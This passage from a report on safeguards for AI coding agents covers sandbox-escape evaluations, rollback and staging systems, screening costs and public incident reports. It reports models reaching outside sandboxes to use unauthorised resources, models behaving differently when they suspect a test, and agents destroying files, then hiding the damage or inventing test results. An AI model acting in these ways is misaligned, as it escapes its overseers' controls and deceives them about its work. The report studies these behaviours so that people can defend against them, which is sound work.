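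These figures probably come from Siren, an evaluation described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), adds that Anthropic used 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some tasks stressed urgency or told the model to search for something, but none gave it permission to leave the sandbox. A secure outer sandbox kept the tests away from real systems.

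Siren distinguishes reaching outside the boundary from using what is there. It also counts cases where the model used something without reasonable grounds to think it was authorised to. This unjustified use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, but those newer models still reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

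The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so 3.1% is not the rate at which Mythos 5.2 would leave a sandbox in ordinary work. Still, its restraint is incomplete, and a company whose agents met 1,000 similar situations could expect about 31 in which an agent used something it should not have been able to reach. Mythos 5 would have used the same flaws more than a third of the time, so a company that relies on restraint has to test it again whenever it changes models. Anthropic has not fully established why its newer models improved, which makes it harder to predict how the next one will behave.

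Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. In a separate set of behavioral audits, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how such awareness changes the model's behavior. Awareness probably doesn't explain most of the improvement in Siren. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores in the audits (35% and 36%), but Mythos 5.1 made unjustified use of outside resources in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. The audits and Siren are different tests, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

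When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what its limits were, and to stop and report if they lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by 68–96%. Adding auto mode and a tool for reporting flaws reduced unjustified use to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. A company can adopt these measures cheaply. But Siren includes a tempting shortcut and no attacker who plants instructions to take it, so the results may not carry over to prompt injection. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of insecure sandboxes.

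Anthropic says that none of these measures replaces a properly configured sandbox. Telling a model about its limits is useful only if the limits exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines 2026 cybersecurity tests in which the models were told they had no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them. The example company should therefore check its sandbox from the inside, by asking the agent to write to a forbidden folder and contact a forbidden site. Typing the same commands into Claude Code by hand is a poor test, because commands entered that way usually run outside the sandbox.

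## Staging changes and undoing them

A sandbox can't protect the files an agent has to edit, so the company needs a way to recover them. It can stage the agent's changes, holding them apart from the real files until someone accepts them, or take snapshots to restore later. Both work well for files on one computer but less well for payments, messages and shared records, because other people and systems act on those.

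### What a snapshot covers

Restoring a snapshot changes only what the snapshot contains. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and grouped their snapshots by scope.

| Scope | What the snapshot saves | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and workflow | Messages, intermediate results and the steps still to run | Project files and running programs | LangGraph, which saves after each step of a workflow |
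| Project files | The contents of the agent's working folder | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere | Cline, which saves after file changes and terminal commands |
| Whole machine | The sandbox's files and the memory of its running programs | Outside services, and any agent records kept outside the sandbox | E2B, which saves when the developer's program asks it to |

Suppose the example agent installs a newer version of a library, edits ten files to match and starts a test server. Restoring a snapshot of the project would undo the edits, but the new library would stay installed and the server would keep running the new code. Restoring only the conversation would remove the edits from the agent's record of its work but leave them on disk.

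A snapshot can also miss files within its scope. Hermes, a general-purpose agent that saves copies of project files, skips any file larger than 10 MB by default. If it overwrites a 50 MB test database in the repository, it has no copy to restore.

### How YoloFS holds changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that combines staging with snapshots. It covers every file the agent can reach, not just the project folder. When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and applies the change to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the original in place. The agent reads its own changes as if they had been made to the real files, while the user's other programs still read the originals.

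YoloFS also keeps a journal that records each change and what was there before it. After each command, YoloFS adds a marker that serves as a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier marker. The journal keeps the undone changes too, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake, and the user can see what went wrong.

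At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work, because YoloFS rejects commit requests from the agent's processes.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS screens access to files outside the project. In the earlier scenario of a tampered package, the build script tries to read the developer's SSH key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the developer for permission, naming the file. If the developer refuses or doesn't answer in time, the script can't read the key. The script's changes to the shell settings stay in staging, where the agent or the developer can discard them.

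Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. When the code-checking tool deleted two files, for example, the agent judged this unusual for such a tool and returned to the previous snapshot.

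In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage as normal. One command copied the source code to a deployment folder and deleted the original. Another replaced the project's settings with standard ones while installing software, and a third reset configuration files it was supposed to repair. Each time, the damage resembled the job the user had requested. The damage was still reversible because the user had not yet committed the changes.

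The test did not measure whether users would have rejected those changes. A user might have found the agent's explanation convincing. Even if users had accepted every change, YoloFS would have reduced harmful outcomes from 10 to three. But with only 11 tasks, the agent's true rate of self-correction could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects contained 10 to 41 lines of code, and two deleted files are easier to notice in a project that small than among the thousands of files a real build can change.

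Reviewing staged changes is a form of screening done after the command has run. The user can judge the command's actual effects and makes one decision per session instead of hundreds. This should reduce approval fatigue, though a long list of changed files could bring it back.

Committing the agent's version of a file could also overwrite edits that a colleague made while that version was staged. Zhong and colleagues leave such conflicts to other tools. YoloFS protects the original files only until the commit, so the company still needs version control or backups afterwards.

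### Restoring programs and conversations as well

YoloFS restores files but not the memory of running programs. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files can leave a running program holding the contents of files that no longer exist, while restoring only the program can make it resume work on files that have since changed. DeltaBox therefore saves both at the same moment and restores the files before restarting the program.

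DeltaBox can take a snapshot after nearly every step because it saves only what has changed. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, a step changed an average of 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the stored files. On average, saving a snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds and restoring one took 1.86. Dong and colleagues designed DeltaBox for agents that explore many possible solutions and for training, where a system may constantly return to earlier states. Unlike YoloFS, DeltaBox does not have a user review changes before they take effect.

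*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's conversation together with its project files. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what it tried. The system adds that note to the restored conversation, because an agent with no record of its failed attempt might repeat it. On 82 engineering tasks, both models tested completed more tasks with AgentRewind than with the alternatives, which included starting again and having a second model reject unsafe actions. This is evidence that rollback helps agents finish their work, but the tests did not measure how much harm it prevents.

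Notes that survive a rollback can mislead the agent. "The old library doesn't support this function" is still true after the files are restored, but "I have fixed the configuration file" is not. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates general lessons, which its system keeps, from statements about the current state, which its system rolls back along with everything else.

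AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. When it restores an earlier point, it avoids repeating any requests or calls made before that point by copying their results from a log.

### Compensating for effects outside the machine

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Rollback of outside effects is rarer still, and depends on records made at the time of each action. If the example company discovers a false entry in its agent's memory, it needs to know which emails and payments relied on that entry. Most of the surveyed systems keep no such record.

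A company can avoid some of this work by staging outside actions too. *Cordon* places outgoing actions in an "effect outbox" and checks the agent's whole sequence of actions before releasing any of them. But when the agent needs an answer from outside before it can continue, as Gray's travel agent did, the company has to let each step take effect and prepare a way to compensate for it.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to do this for databases. A long transaction can lock records for hours and keep everyone else waiting. They proposed dividing it into smaller transactions, *T1* to *Tn*, each of which commits at once. Every step that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, so *C1* reverses the effect of *T1*, and so on. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

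*T1, T2, …, Tn*

or

*T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1*

Either every step succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Garcia-Molina and Salem called such a sequence a saga.

Suppose a customer orders a $200 item from a shop with ten in stock. The saga has three steps: reserve the item, charge the customer and book a delivery. Another customer reserves an item while the saga is running, and then the delivery booking fails.

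| Event | Items in stock | Net charge to the first customer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | $0 |
| *T1*: reserve one item | 9 | $0 |
| *T2*: charge the customer | 9 | $200 |
| Another customer reserves an item | 8 | $200 |
| *T3*: book the delivery, which fails | 8 | $200 |
| *C2*: refund the customer | 8 | $0 |
| *C1*: return one item to stock | 9 | $0 |

The last step adds one to the current stock. If it wrote back the original figure of ten, the shop would count an item that the other customer had already reserved. Garcia-Molina and Salem similarly explain that cancelling an airline booking must subtract one from the number of reservations, because other people may have booked in the meantime.

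Compensation also leaves traces. The customer's bank statement shows both the payment and the refund. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, makes the same point about reversed bank transfers. Other customers can also see the saga's temporary results. If the shop had only one item, someone else might have found it sold out and gone elsewhere, and restocking it would not bring that person back.

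The compensating step can fail as well. If a refund request gets no reply, the shop has to try again without refunding the customer twice. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* therefore recommends making each step safe to repeat. If the payment service is slow, a charge that seemed to have failed can also go through after its refund. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists this as a known failure. It also warns against sending an email or making a payout while a later step could still force the saga to undo earlier steps. The shop should therefore send its confirmation only after it has booked the delivery.

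An ordinary database rollback needs only the log of old values, but undoing a saga requires the program that carries out the compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing that program in the database before committing the step it reverses, so that a crash cannot destroy it. Before an agent takes a payment, a company could similarly save the refund instructions where the agent can't change them.

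*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. In one example, agents book a flight and a hotel separately for a trip. If the airline later cancels the flight, the agents may have lost track of how the bookings are related and leave the hotel booking active. SagaLLM records each action, its compensating action and the other actions that depend on it. When the flight is cancelled, the system uses these records to find what else it has to cancel. Separate agents with short, focused contexts check the results, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to find its own errors.

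The scenarios in the paper include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating travel to a wedding, so they offer little evidence about real refunds. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM also has a language model write the compensating actions when it sets up the workflow. A model that misunderstands a refund policy could write a compensating action that fails when the company needs it. The company should test these compensating actions in advance, at least for actions that involve money or customer data.

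### When undo erases a colleague's work

Restoring an old file can cause the same error as writing back the old stock figure. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, let someone else edit it, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change. They repeated each case with four versions of the file.

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
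| Restore the whole file | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy to isolate the agent's change | Removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's work | Left the file alone |

All four versions of the file gave the same result in every case. Only the merge could remove the agent's change while keeping later work, and only when the two edits did not overlap. When they did, the software could at best leave the decision to a person.

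Undoing a change in Git can remove the wrong person's work. A common way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. When a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was recoverable because the file was still on disk, but anyone who assumed the undo had worked would have kept the agent's mistake.

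The database experiment shows why a company can't test an undo just by checking that it restores the original state. An agent created a table in SQLite, a colleague added a row to it, and Waghmare and Sufi then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the colleague's row was gone. A safer procedure first checked whether anyone had added data, and kept the table if they had.

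Waghmare and Sufi reversed an agent's update to an existing record only if the record still held the value the agent had written. If a colleague had since changed that record, the reversal did nothing. Reversing an update also left a colleague's changes to other records intact.

These experiments used a few small, deliberately chosen cases, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. They also made the changes one after another. In a busy database, someone could change a record between the check and the reversal, so a real system would need to do both in a single transaction.

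### Why a restored agent can make new mistakes

A snapshot can be accurate and still give an agent a false picture of its situation. Wu, Li and colleagues identified five ways this happens and looked for them in 1,735 runs (347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems), restoring each run from a randomly chosen snapshot.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
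| Incomplete internal state coverage | The snapshot leaves out something the agent relies on | The agent's record shows that a deployment file passed its check, but the file itself has reverted to an unchecked template | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint state | Parts of the restored state come from different moments | The conversation comes from after a successful test, but the code comes from before the repair | 28.2% |
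| External state mismatch | The outside world has changed since the snapshot | A saved list of staff still includes someone who has left | 11.4% |
| Unbound nondeterministic replay | Repeating a step gives a different result | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time and misses it the second time | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effects | An outside action remains, but the agent's record of it is gone | The agent creates a second access key because it has no record of the first, which stays active | 2.3% |

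Wu, Li and colleagues counted a failure if it affected anything that could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it did, so the high percentages do not mean that two-thirds of rollbacks cause damage. The low figure for unrecorded effects is also misleading for a company like the one in the example, because few of the benchmark tasks used outside services. Attackers could exploit the failures deliberately. The researchers built attacks around 30 of their findings, and all 30 succeeded.

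Saving more of the machine's state prevents some of these failures. E2B, which saves files and memory together, had no cases of missing or inconsistent internal state. It still had 55 runs in which the outside world no longer matched the restored state and 175 in which a repeated step gave a different result. DeltaBox's joint snapshots should have similar strengths and the same limits.

A company can reduce the remaining risk by tying each check to the version it examined. If the agent records a fingerprint of the code along with "tests passed", the harness can compare fingerprints after a rollback and rerun the tests if they differ. Wu, Li and colleagues also recommend replacing vague references with exact ones. An instruction to close every account overdue "now" covers different accounts after a rollback than before. The word "now" was the most common of the 1,357 such references they found.

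Payments need a different remedy. If the agent pays a supplier and the system crashes before recording the payment, the restored agent may pay again. Recording the payment first doesn't solve the problem, because a crash could then leave a record of a payment that was never made.

Wu, Li and colleagues tested both acting before recording the action and recording it before acting, on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources. They deliberately interrupted each workflow between the two steps. Acting first led to an error in 90 workflows, and recording first led to an error in 93. These figures are for crashes at the worst moment, so they are not ordinary failure rates, but they do show that changing the order is not enough to prevent these errors.

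The usual solution is to give the payment a permanent identifier, which the harness saves before sending it with the payment. After a crash, the harness resends the request with the same identifier, and the payment service detects the repeat and does not charge again. This works only if the service supports these identifiers and the saved identifier survives the rollback. An agent that generates a new identifier after each restore would still pay twice. Basing the identifier on the invoice number avoids that.

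### How long undo remains possible

Undoing a change becomes harder once someone commits it, again once other people or systems act on it, and again once the last good snapshot expires. Before the commit, the user can discard the change. Afterwards, the company needs a snapshot from before the mistake and has to preserve any legitimate work done since.

Snapshots can expire quickly. Hermes keeps at most 20 per project by default and creates up to one per folder in each turn of the conversation. Suppose an agent makes an error at turn 18 of a 100-turn run, the typical point in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. If every turn changes files, the last good snapshot will be gone by turn 38. Cline and E2B set no such limit by default, but the company then pays for more storage.

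Suppose the example company stages its agent's file changes. It also takes a snapshot of the production database before running any script the agent has written, and keeps each snapshot for seven days. On Monday the agent writes a script to close inactive accounts, but a mistake in the script also closes 200 active ones.

| Time | Event | What undoing the mistake involves |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent writes the script, which waits in staging | The developer discards the script |
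| Monday, 11:00 | The developer accepts the script and runs it | The company restores the snapshot |
| Monday, 15:00 | Customers have placed 30 new orders | The company reopens the 200 accounts one by one, because restoring the whole database would erase the orders |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The billing system emails the 200 customers to say that their accounts are closed | The company reopens the accounts and apologises, but it can't withdraw the emails |
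| The following Monday, 11:00 | The snapshot expires | The company has to work out from other records which accounts were active |

If a customer reports on Wednesday that she can't log in, the company can still repair every account, but it can't stop the emails, which went out 22 hours after the script ran. Holding account-closure emails for three days would have let the company stop them, though some customers whose accounts really had closed would have been told late. Keeping snapshots for 30 days would not have helped with the emails. If nobody had reported the problem until ten days after the mistake, the company would have needed the 30-day snapshots to repair the accounts, and a three-day hold would have been too short to stop the emails.

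## Measuring the cost in capability and time

A three-day hold on emails gives the example company time to catch a mistake but also delays every correct message. Safeguards have four kinds of drawback, and a company can measure each by giving the same agent the same tasks with the safeguard on and off.

| Cost | What the company loses | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Work the agent can no longer do at all | Count tasks that succeed only with the safeguard off, however often the agent retries |
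| Failed or slower tasks | Work that sometimes fails, or takes more steps | Compare success rates, tool calls and finishing times over repeated runs |
| Human attention | Time spent on setup, approvals and review | Count how often someone has to act, and time how long it takes |
| Computing overhead | Processing time, model output and storage | Record the extra seconds, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and disk space |

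The measured effect of a safeguard depends on what the agent would do without it. Automatic screening slows an agent that would otherwise run unchecked, but it saves a lot of time if the agent would otherwise wait for a person to review its actions. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish comparisons with human review.

### Interruptions, retries and checking time

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the cost of manual approval with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox let 9,280 of them run without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until someone answered. Auto-review denied seven of the 720. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three.

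If each answer takes ten seconds, 720 requests take two hours of a developer's time. The agent can be delayed far longer, because a request that arrives after the developer has gone home stops work until morning. Trębacz and colleagues write that manual mode often makes long background sessions impossible.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Someone still has to review those pull requests, and the ninefold figure does not include that time.

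People may switch off a safeguard that requires too much attention. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

When auto mode wrongly blocks a call, the agent usually has to retry once. At Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before wrong blocks alone reached the limit of 20 per session. But unattended runs are more fragile than this suggests, because Claude Code ends the process at that limit, or after three blocks in a row, when nobody is available to ask. Three unrelated errors would almost never occur in a row, but an agent that tries three versions of the same legitimate command could be wrongly blocked each time.

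Anthropic says the classifier adds a small number of tokens to each tool call. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that auto mode may also slightly affect cost and delay.

StepGuard, a much smaller screening model from Zheng and colleagues, took 0.6 seconds and produced about 196 tokens per check. The test tasks needed about four checks each, which added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. At that speed, an agent that made 500 calls would wait five minutes for checks.

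### Task success with and without a screen

Zheng and colleagues also measured how many harmless tasks one agent completed with and without StepGuard. Two of their three benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, test resistance to prompt injection. The third, AgentHarm, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests.

| Benchmark | Harmless tasks completed, no screen | With StepGuard | Attack success, no screen | With StepGuard |
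|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 90.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 66.7% | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| AgentHarm | 70.9% | 52.8% | 22.8 (harm score) | 3.4 (harm score) |

The one-point gain on AgentDojo is probably due to chance. On AgentHarm, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with the screen than without it. Another screening model, ShieldAgent-THU, lowered the harm score further, to 1.3, but completion fell to 18.7%. A screen that performs well on one kind of work can therefore reduce completion too much on another.

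Some of this loss comes from poor calibration. Zheng and colleagues trained a second version of StepGuard without the step that balances its errors on safe and unsafe actions. With this stricter version, the agent completed 85.3% of AgentDojo tasks and 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks, five to seven percentage points less than with the original, and attack success was only 0.3 points lower on each benchmark.

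### Why the 25% output figure does not show cause

Anthropic reports that at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, users of the mode "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). That doesn't necessarily mean 25% more merged work, because Anthropic does not define "ship" and a count of pull requests ignores their size and quality. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it compared these users with their colleagues or with their own earlier output.

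Either comparison could mislead, because people choose whether and when to use auto mode. The Nuro engineer whom Vorwerck interviewed had begun building his own automatic approval system before auto mode existed, and he usually runs three or four sessions at once. He would probably produce more pull requests than most colleagues in any mode. A cloud engineer at Gusto switches to checking each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, so auto mode may get more of the quick, low-risk work.

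If a company adopted auto mode while its models were also improving, comparing its output before and after would not separate the effects of the two changes. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports a 76% increase in pull request frequency as the company's engineers took up AI coding tools in general, not auto mode alone.

A fairer test would randomly assign which developers get auto mode as their default. It would then compare everyone in both groups, including anyone who changed the setting, and count how many merged changes the company later had to reverse.

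### Confinement blocks some work and hides some activity

Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which suggests that confinement can save users' attention. But that figure doesn't measure how many tasks failed because the sandbox blocked something they needed.

In some of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. An agent that cannot run the tests may still write a repair, but it cannot confirm that the repair works. If the network is off, a build that has to download a library fails on every retry.

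Someone can usually fix this by changing the sandbox's settings, but that takes time too. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A count of permission prompts doesn't include this work, which an administrator may have to do instead of the developer.

A virtual machine also limits what the security team can see, because the monitoring software on employees' computers can't track activity inside it. A company can measure this loss by simulating an attack inside and outside the virtual machine and comparing how long the security team takes to notice each one. A company whose rules require live monitoring may be unable to use the agent at all.

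Poor visibility can also lead a developer to loosen the confinement. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit inside it.

### A test on 112 routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues compared five setups on 112 tasks to measure how much YoloFS, their staging file system, hinders ordinary work. Each task asked for one file operation, such as copying or deleting, inside the project folder, outside it or through a link. A program played the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" where it could. They counted an interaction whenever the agent could not continue until the user acted.

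| Setup | Model | Success | Tool calls per task | Interactions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of YoloFS, because they use the same harness and model. The difference in success is about one task. The difference in interactions is more informative. Inside the project folder, Claude Code needed 0.8 interactions per task without YoloFS and none with YoloFS, which prompted only about files outside the project.

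However, the count leaves out the review at the end of a session, when the user decides whether to commit the staged changes. This review doesn't delay the agent, which has already finished, but it does take the user's time. The test also can't show whether YoloFS would get in the way of harder work, because single file operations are so easy that most setups scored close to 100%.

In the other rows, confinement led to extra tool calls and failed tasks. Codex tried commands in its sandbox first and, when the sandbox blocked one, asked the user and ran it again. This raised its average to 1.8 tool calls per task. Gemini CLI completed 92% of tasks inside the project but only 55% of those outside, mostly because its fixed policy refused access. Gemini CLI's use of a different model can't explain the failures caused by the policy.

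### The overhead of staging and snapshots

YoloFS adds almost no delay to ordinary file access. Zhong and colleagues measured read and write speeds within about 2% of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. They also replayed a developer's work on the Linux kernel, including builds and a series of code changes. YoloFS matched Ext4 until the final commit, which took an extra 3.5 seconds for more than 100,000 files.

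The speed test used a 1 GB file that was already in staging, so it left out the copy that YoloFS makes when an agent first opens a file for writing. That copy takes almost no time for source code, but for a 50 GB database file, just reading the original at the test disk's speed of 0.5 GB per second would take at least 100 seconds.

Simpler designs copy much more. The prototype in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) copies the whole project folder before any command that might change it. In Yan's test, installing a software package in a 250 MB project took 4.69 seconds without the copy and 6.51 seconds with it. The paper gives the overhead as 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, but 1.82 extra seconds on 4.69 is 39%.

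The delay in seconds is more useful than either percentage because it depends on the size of the folder, not on the command. If copying time grows in proportion to folder size, a 2.5 GB project would add about 18 seconds even to a command that finishes instantly. The prototype also deletes its copy whenever a command reports success, so it can reverse a failed installation but not a deletion that succeeded.

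Saving the memory of running programs as well as files is slower still in most systems. In tests by Dong and colleagues, E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.42 seconds to restore one. DeltaBox saves a snapshot in 11 milliseconds, which doesn't delay the agent because it happens while the model is generating its next action. Restoring one usually takes 2 milliseconds, or 9 if DeltaBox has already discarded the copy it keeps in memory.

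Dong and colleagues also replayed 12 coding runs in which an agent explored many possible solutions. Saving and restoring added 1–2% to the running time with DeltaBox and 64–86% with E2B. In their tests, an average run saved its state 26 times and restored it 28 times. With E2B, an agent that seldom returns to an earlier state would lose much less time than these runs did, because 26 saves without any restores take about 28 seconds.

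### Why work that needs a live reply cannot simply be staged

Faster snapshots do not help when an agent needs an answer from an outside service, as Gray's travel agent did. An agent can keep working with a staged file, but an outside service has no staged version unless its owner has built one.

Suppose the example agent asks a cloud provider for a new server and then has to install the company's software on it. The provider's reply contains the server's address. If the harness holds the request until the developer reviews the session, there is no server or address, so the agent can't continue. The harness could invent an address, but the installation would fail. An email is easier to stage because the agent can often finish its task without a reply.

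A delay can also change the result of an action. If the harness delays a flight booking by an hour, the price may rise or the last seat may sell, and any plans the agent has based on that booking will then be wrong.

For a request that has to run at once, such as starting a cloud server, Yan suggests taking a compensating action if a later check fails. The system would tell the cloud provider to shut the server down, though the company would still pay for the time it ran. The company could instead let the agent practise on a test version of the service and then repeat the accepted steps on the real one, but the real service may respond differently from the test version.

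To estimate how much of the agent's work would be impossible under staging, the company can search past sessions for calls that changed an outside system and returned something the agent needed later. Each of those calls needs screening before it runs, unless the company can easily offset its effects afterward.

### Which figures can be compared

| Safeguard | Measured cost or saving | Conditions |
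|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Nine times longer between interruptions | All Claude Code use, against the previous default (Vorwerck) |
| Auto mode | About 25% more pull requests | Users who chose auto mode, with no stated comparison group (Anthropic) |
| Auto-review | 3 stops for a person instead of 720 | An illustration based on 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, with a sandbox already on (Trębacz and colleagues) |
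| StepGuard | Task success from 1 point higher to 18 points lower; 0.6 seconds per check | One agent model on three benchmarks, with speed measured on AgentDojo (Zheng and colleagues) |
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% fewer permission prompts | Against asking for approval without a sandbox (Anthropic) |
| YoloFS | 0.4 interactions per task instead of 0.9; success 99% against 98% | 112 single file operations, with automatic approval and no count of the final review (Zhong and colleagues) |
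| Copying the whole project | 1.82 seconds per command | One package installation in a 250 MB project (Yan) |
| DeltaBox | 1–2% more running time | 12 replayed coding runs with frequent restores (Dong and colleagues) |

The interruption figures cannot be used to rank the products. Anthropic's 84% is the share of prompts that a sandbox removed, while OpenAI's comparison starts after a sandbox had handled 93% of the actions. The ninefold figure measures the time between interruptions, which can rise because the agent asks less often or because each step takes longer.

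The snapshot times are also hard to compare because Yan's prototype copies only files, DeltaBox saves memory too, and the tests ran on different machines. The success rates don't show that recovery reduces capability less than screening does, since copying a file is much easier than the tasks in StepGuard's benchmarks.

Comparisons within a single test are safer, such as Claude Code with and without YoloFS, one agent with and without StepGuard, or DeltaBox and E2B on the same recorded runs. To choose between strategies, the example company would have to run its own tasks under each one and count the time its staff spend on setup and review.

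## Learning from incidents which safeguards failed together

Tests on routine tasks show how much safeguards hinder ordinary work, but they rarely include the accidents that safeguards exist to stop, so a company has to learn about those from incidents elsewhere. It can start with the harmful action and look for the check that should have caught it, the access limit that should have kept it away from anything valuable, and the backup that should have restored what was lost. Some of these safeguards will have failed, and others will never have existed. The company should then look at whether a single fault caused several of the failures.

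Suppose the example company's agent deletes the customer records and their backups. The classifier wrongly judged that the user wanted the deletion, and the agent's credential let it delete both. This is a joint failure, a case in which every safeguard that could have stopped or repaired the harm fails. Confinement and recovery both failed because of the credential, which makes it a common cause, a single fault that makes several safeguards fail together. A second backup that the same credential could delete would not have helped, but a credential that couldn't delete backups would have let the company restore the records despite the classifier's mistake.

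### What 290 public reports contain

The 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public vulnerability database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

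The collection's 290 reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. They assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user, and a report could have more than one cause.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
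|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | An action that did not match the user's intent (130), an instruction the model did not follow (56), prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | A protection that failed (147), a fixed policy that did not suit the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval of a prompt that did not reveal the effect (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, 201 more than the number of reports. Each report can add at most two to that excess, so at least 101 reports involved more than one of the three. In one case, a user switched off Cursor's delete protection so the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The rigid protection, the user's response to it and the model's error all contributed.

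The 83 weaknesses are flaws that someone noticed before any demonstrated damage, and many are probably flaws in harnesses, so the harness total does not show that harnesses cause the most harm. The detailed counts show how protections fail. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell. In 28, the harness dropped an instruction from the model's context when shortening a long conversation. A more obedient model would not have helped in those cases, because it no longer had the instruction.

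Agents also usually failed to acknowledge the harm. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Where the outcome is known, 40% of losses were permanent (23% complete and 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

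### Why these reports cannot give rates

We can't calculate an accident rate from the 290 reports, because nobody has counted all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Of these reports, 97 concern Claude Code and 28 concern Copilot. Claude Code may be more dangerous, or it may have more users who run long tasks and post on GitHub. Ninety-seven accidents would be one per thousand sessions if there were 97,000 sessions, or one per million if there were 97 million.

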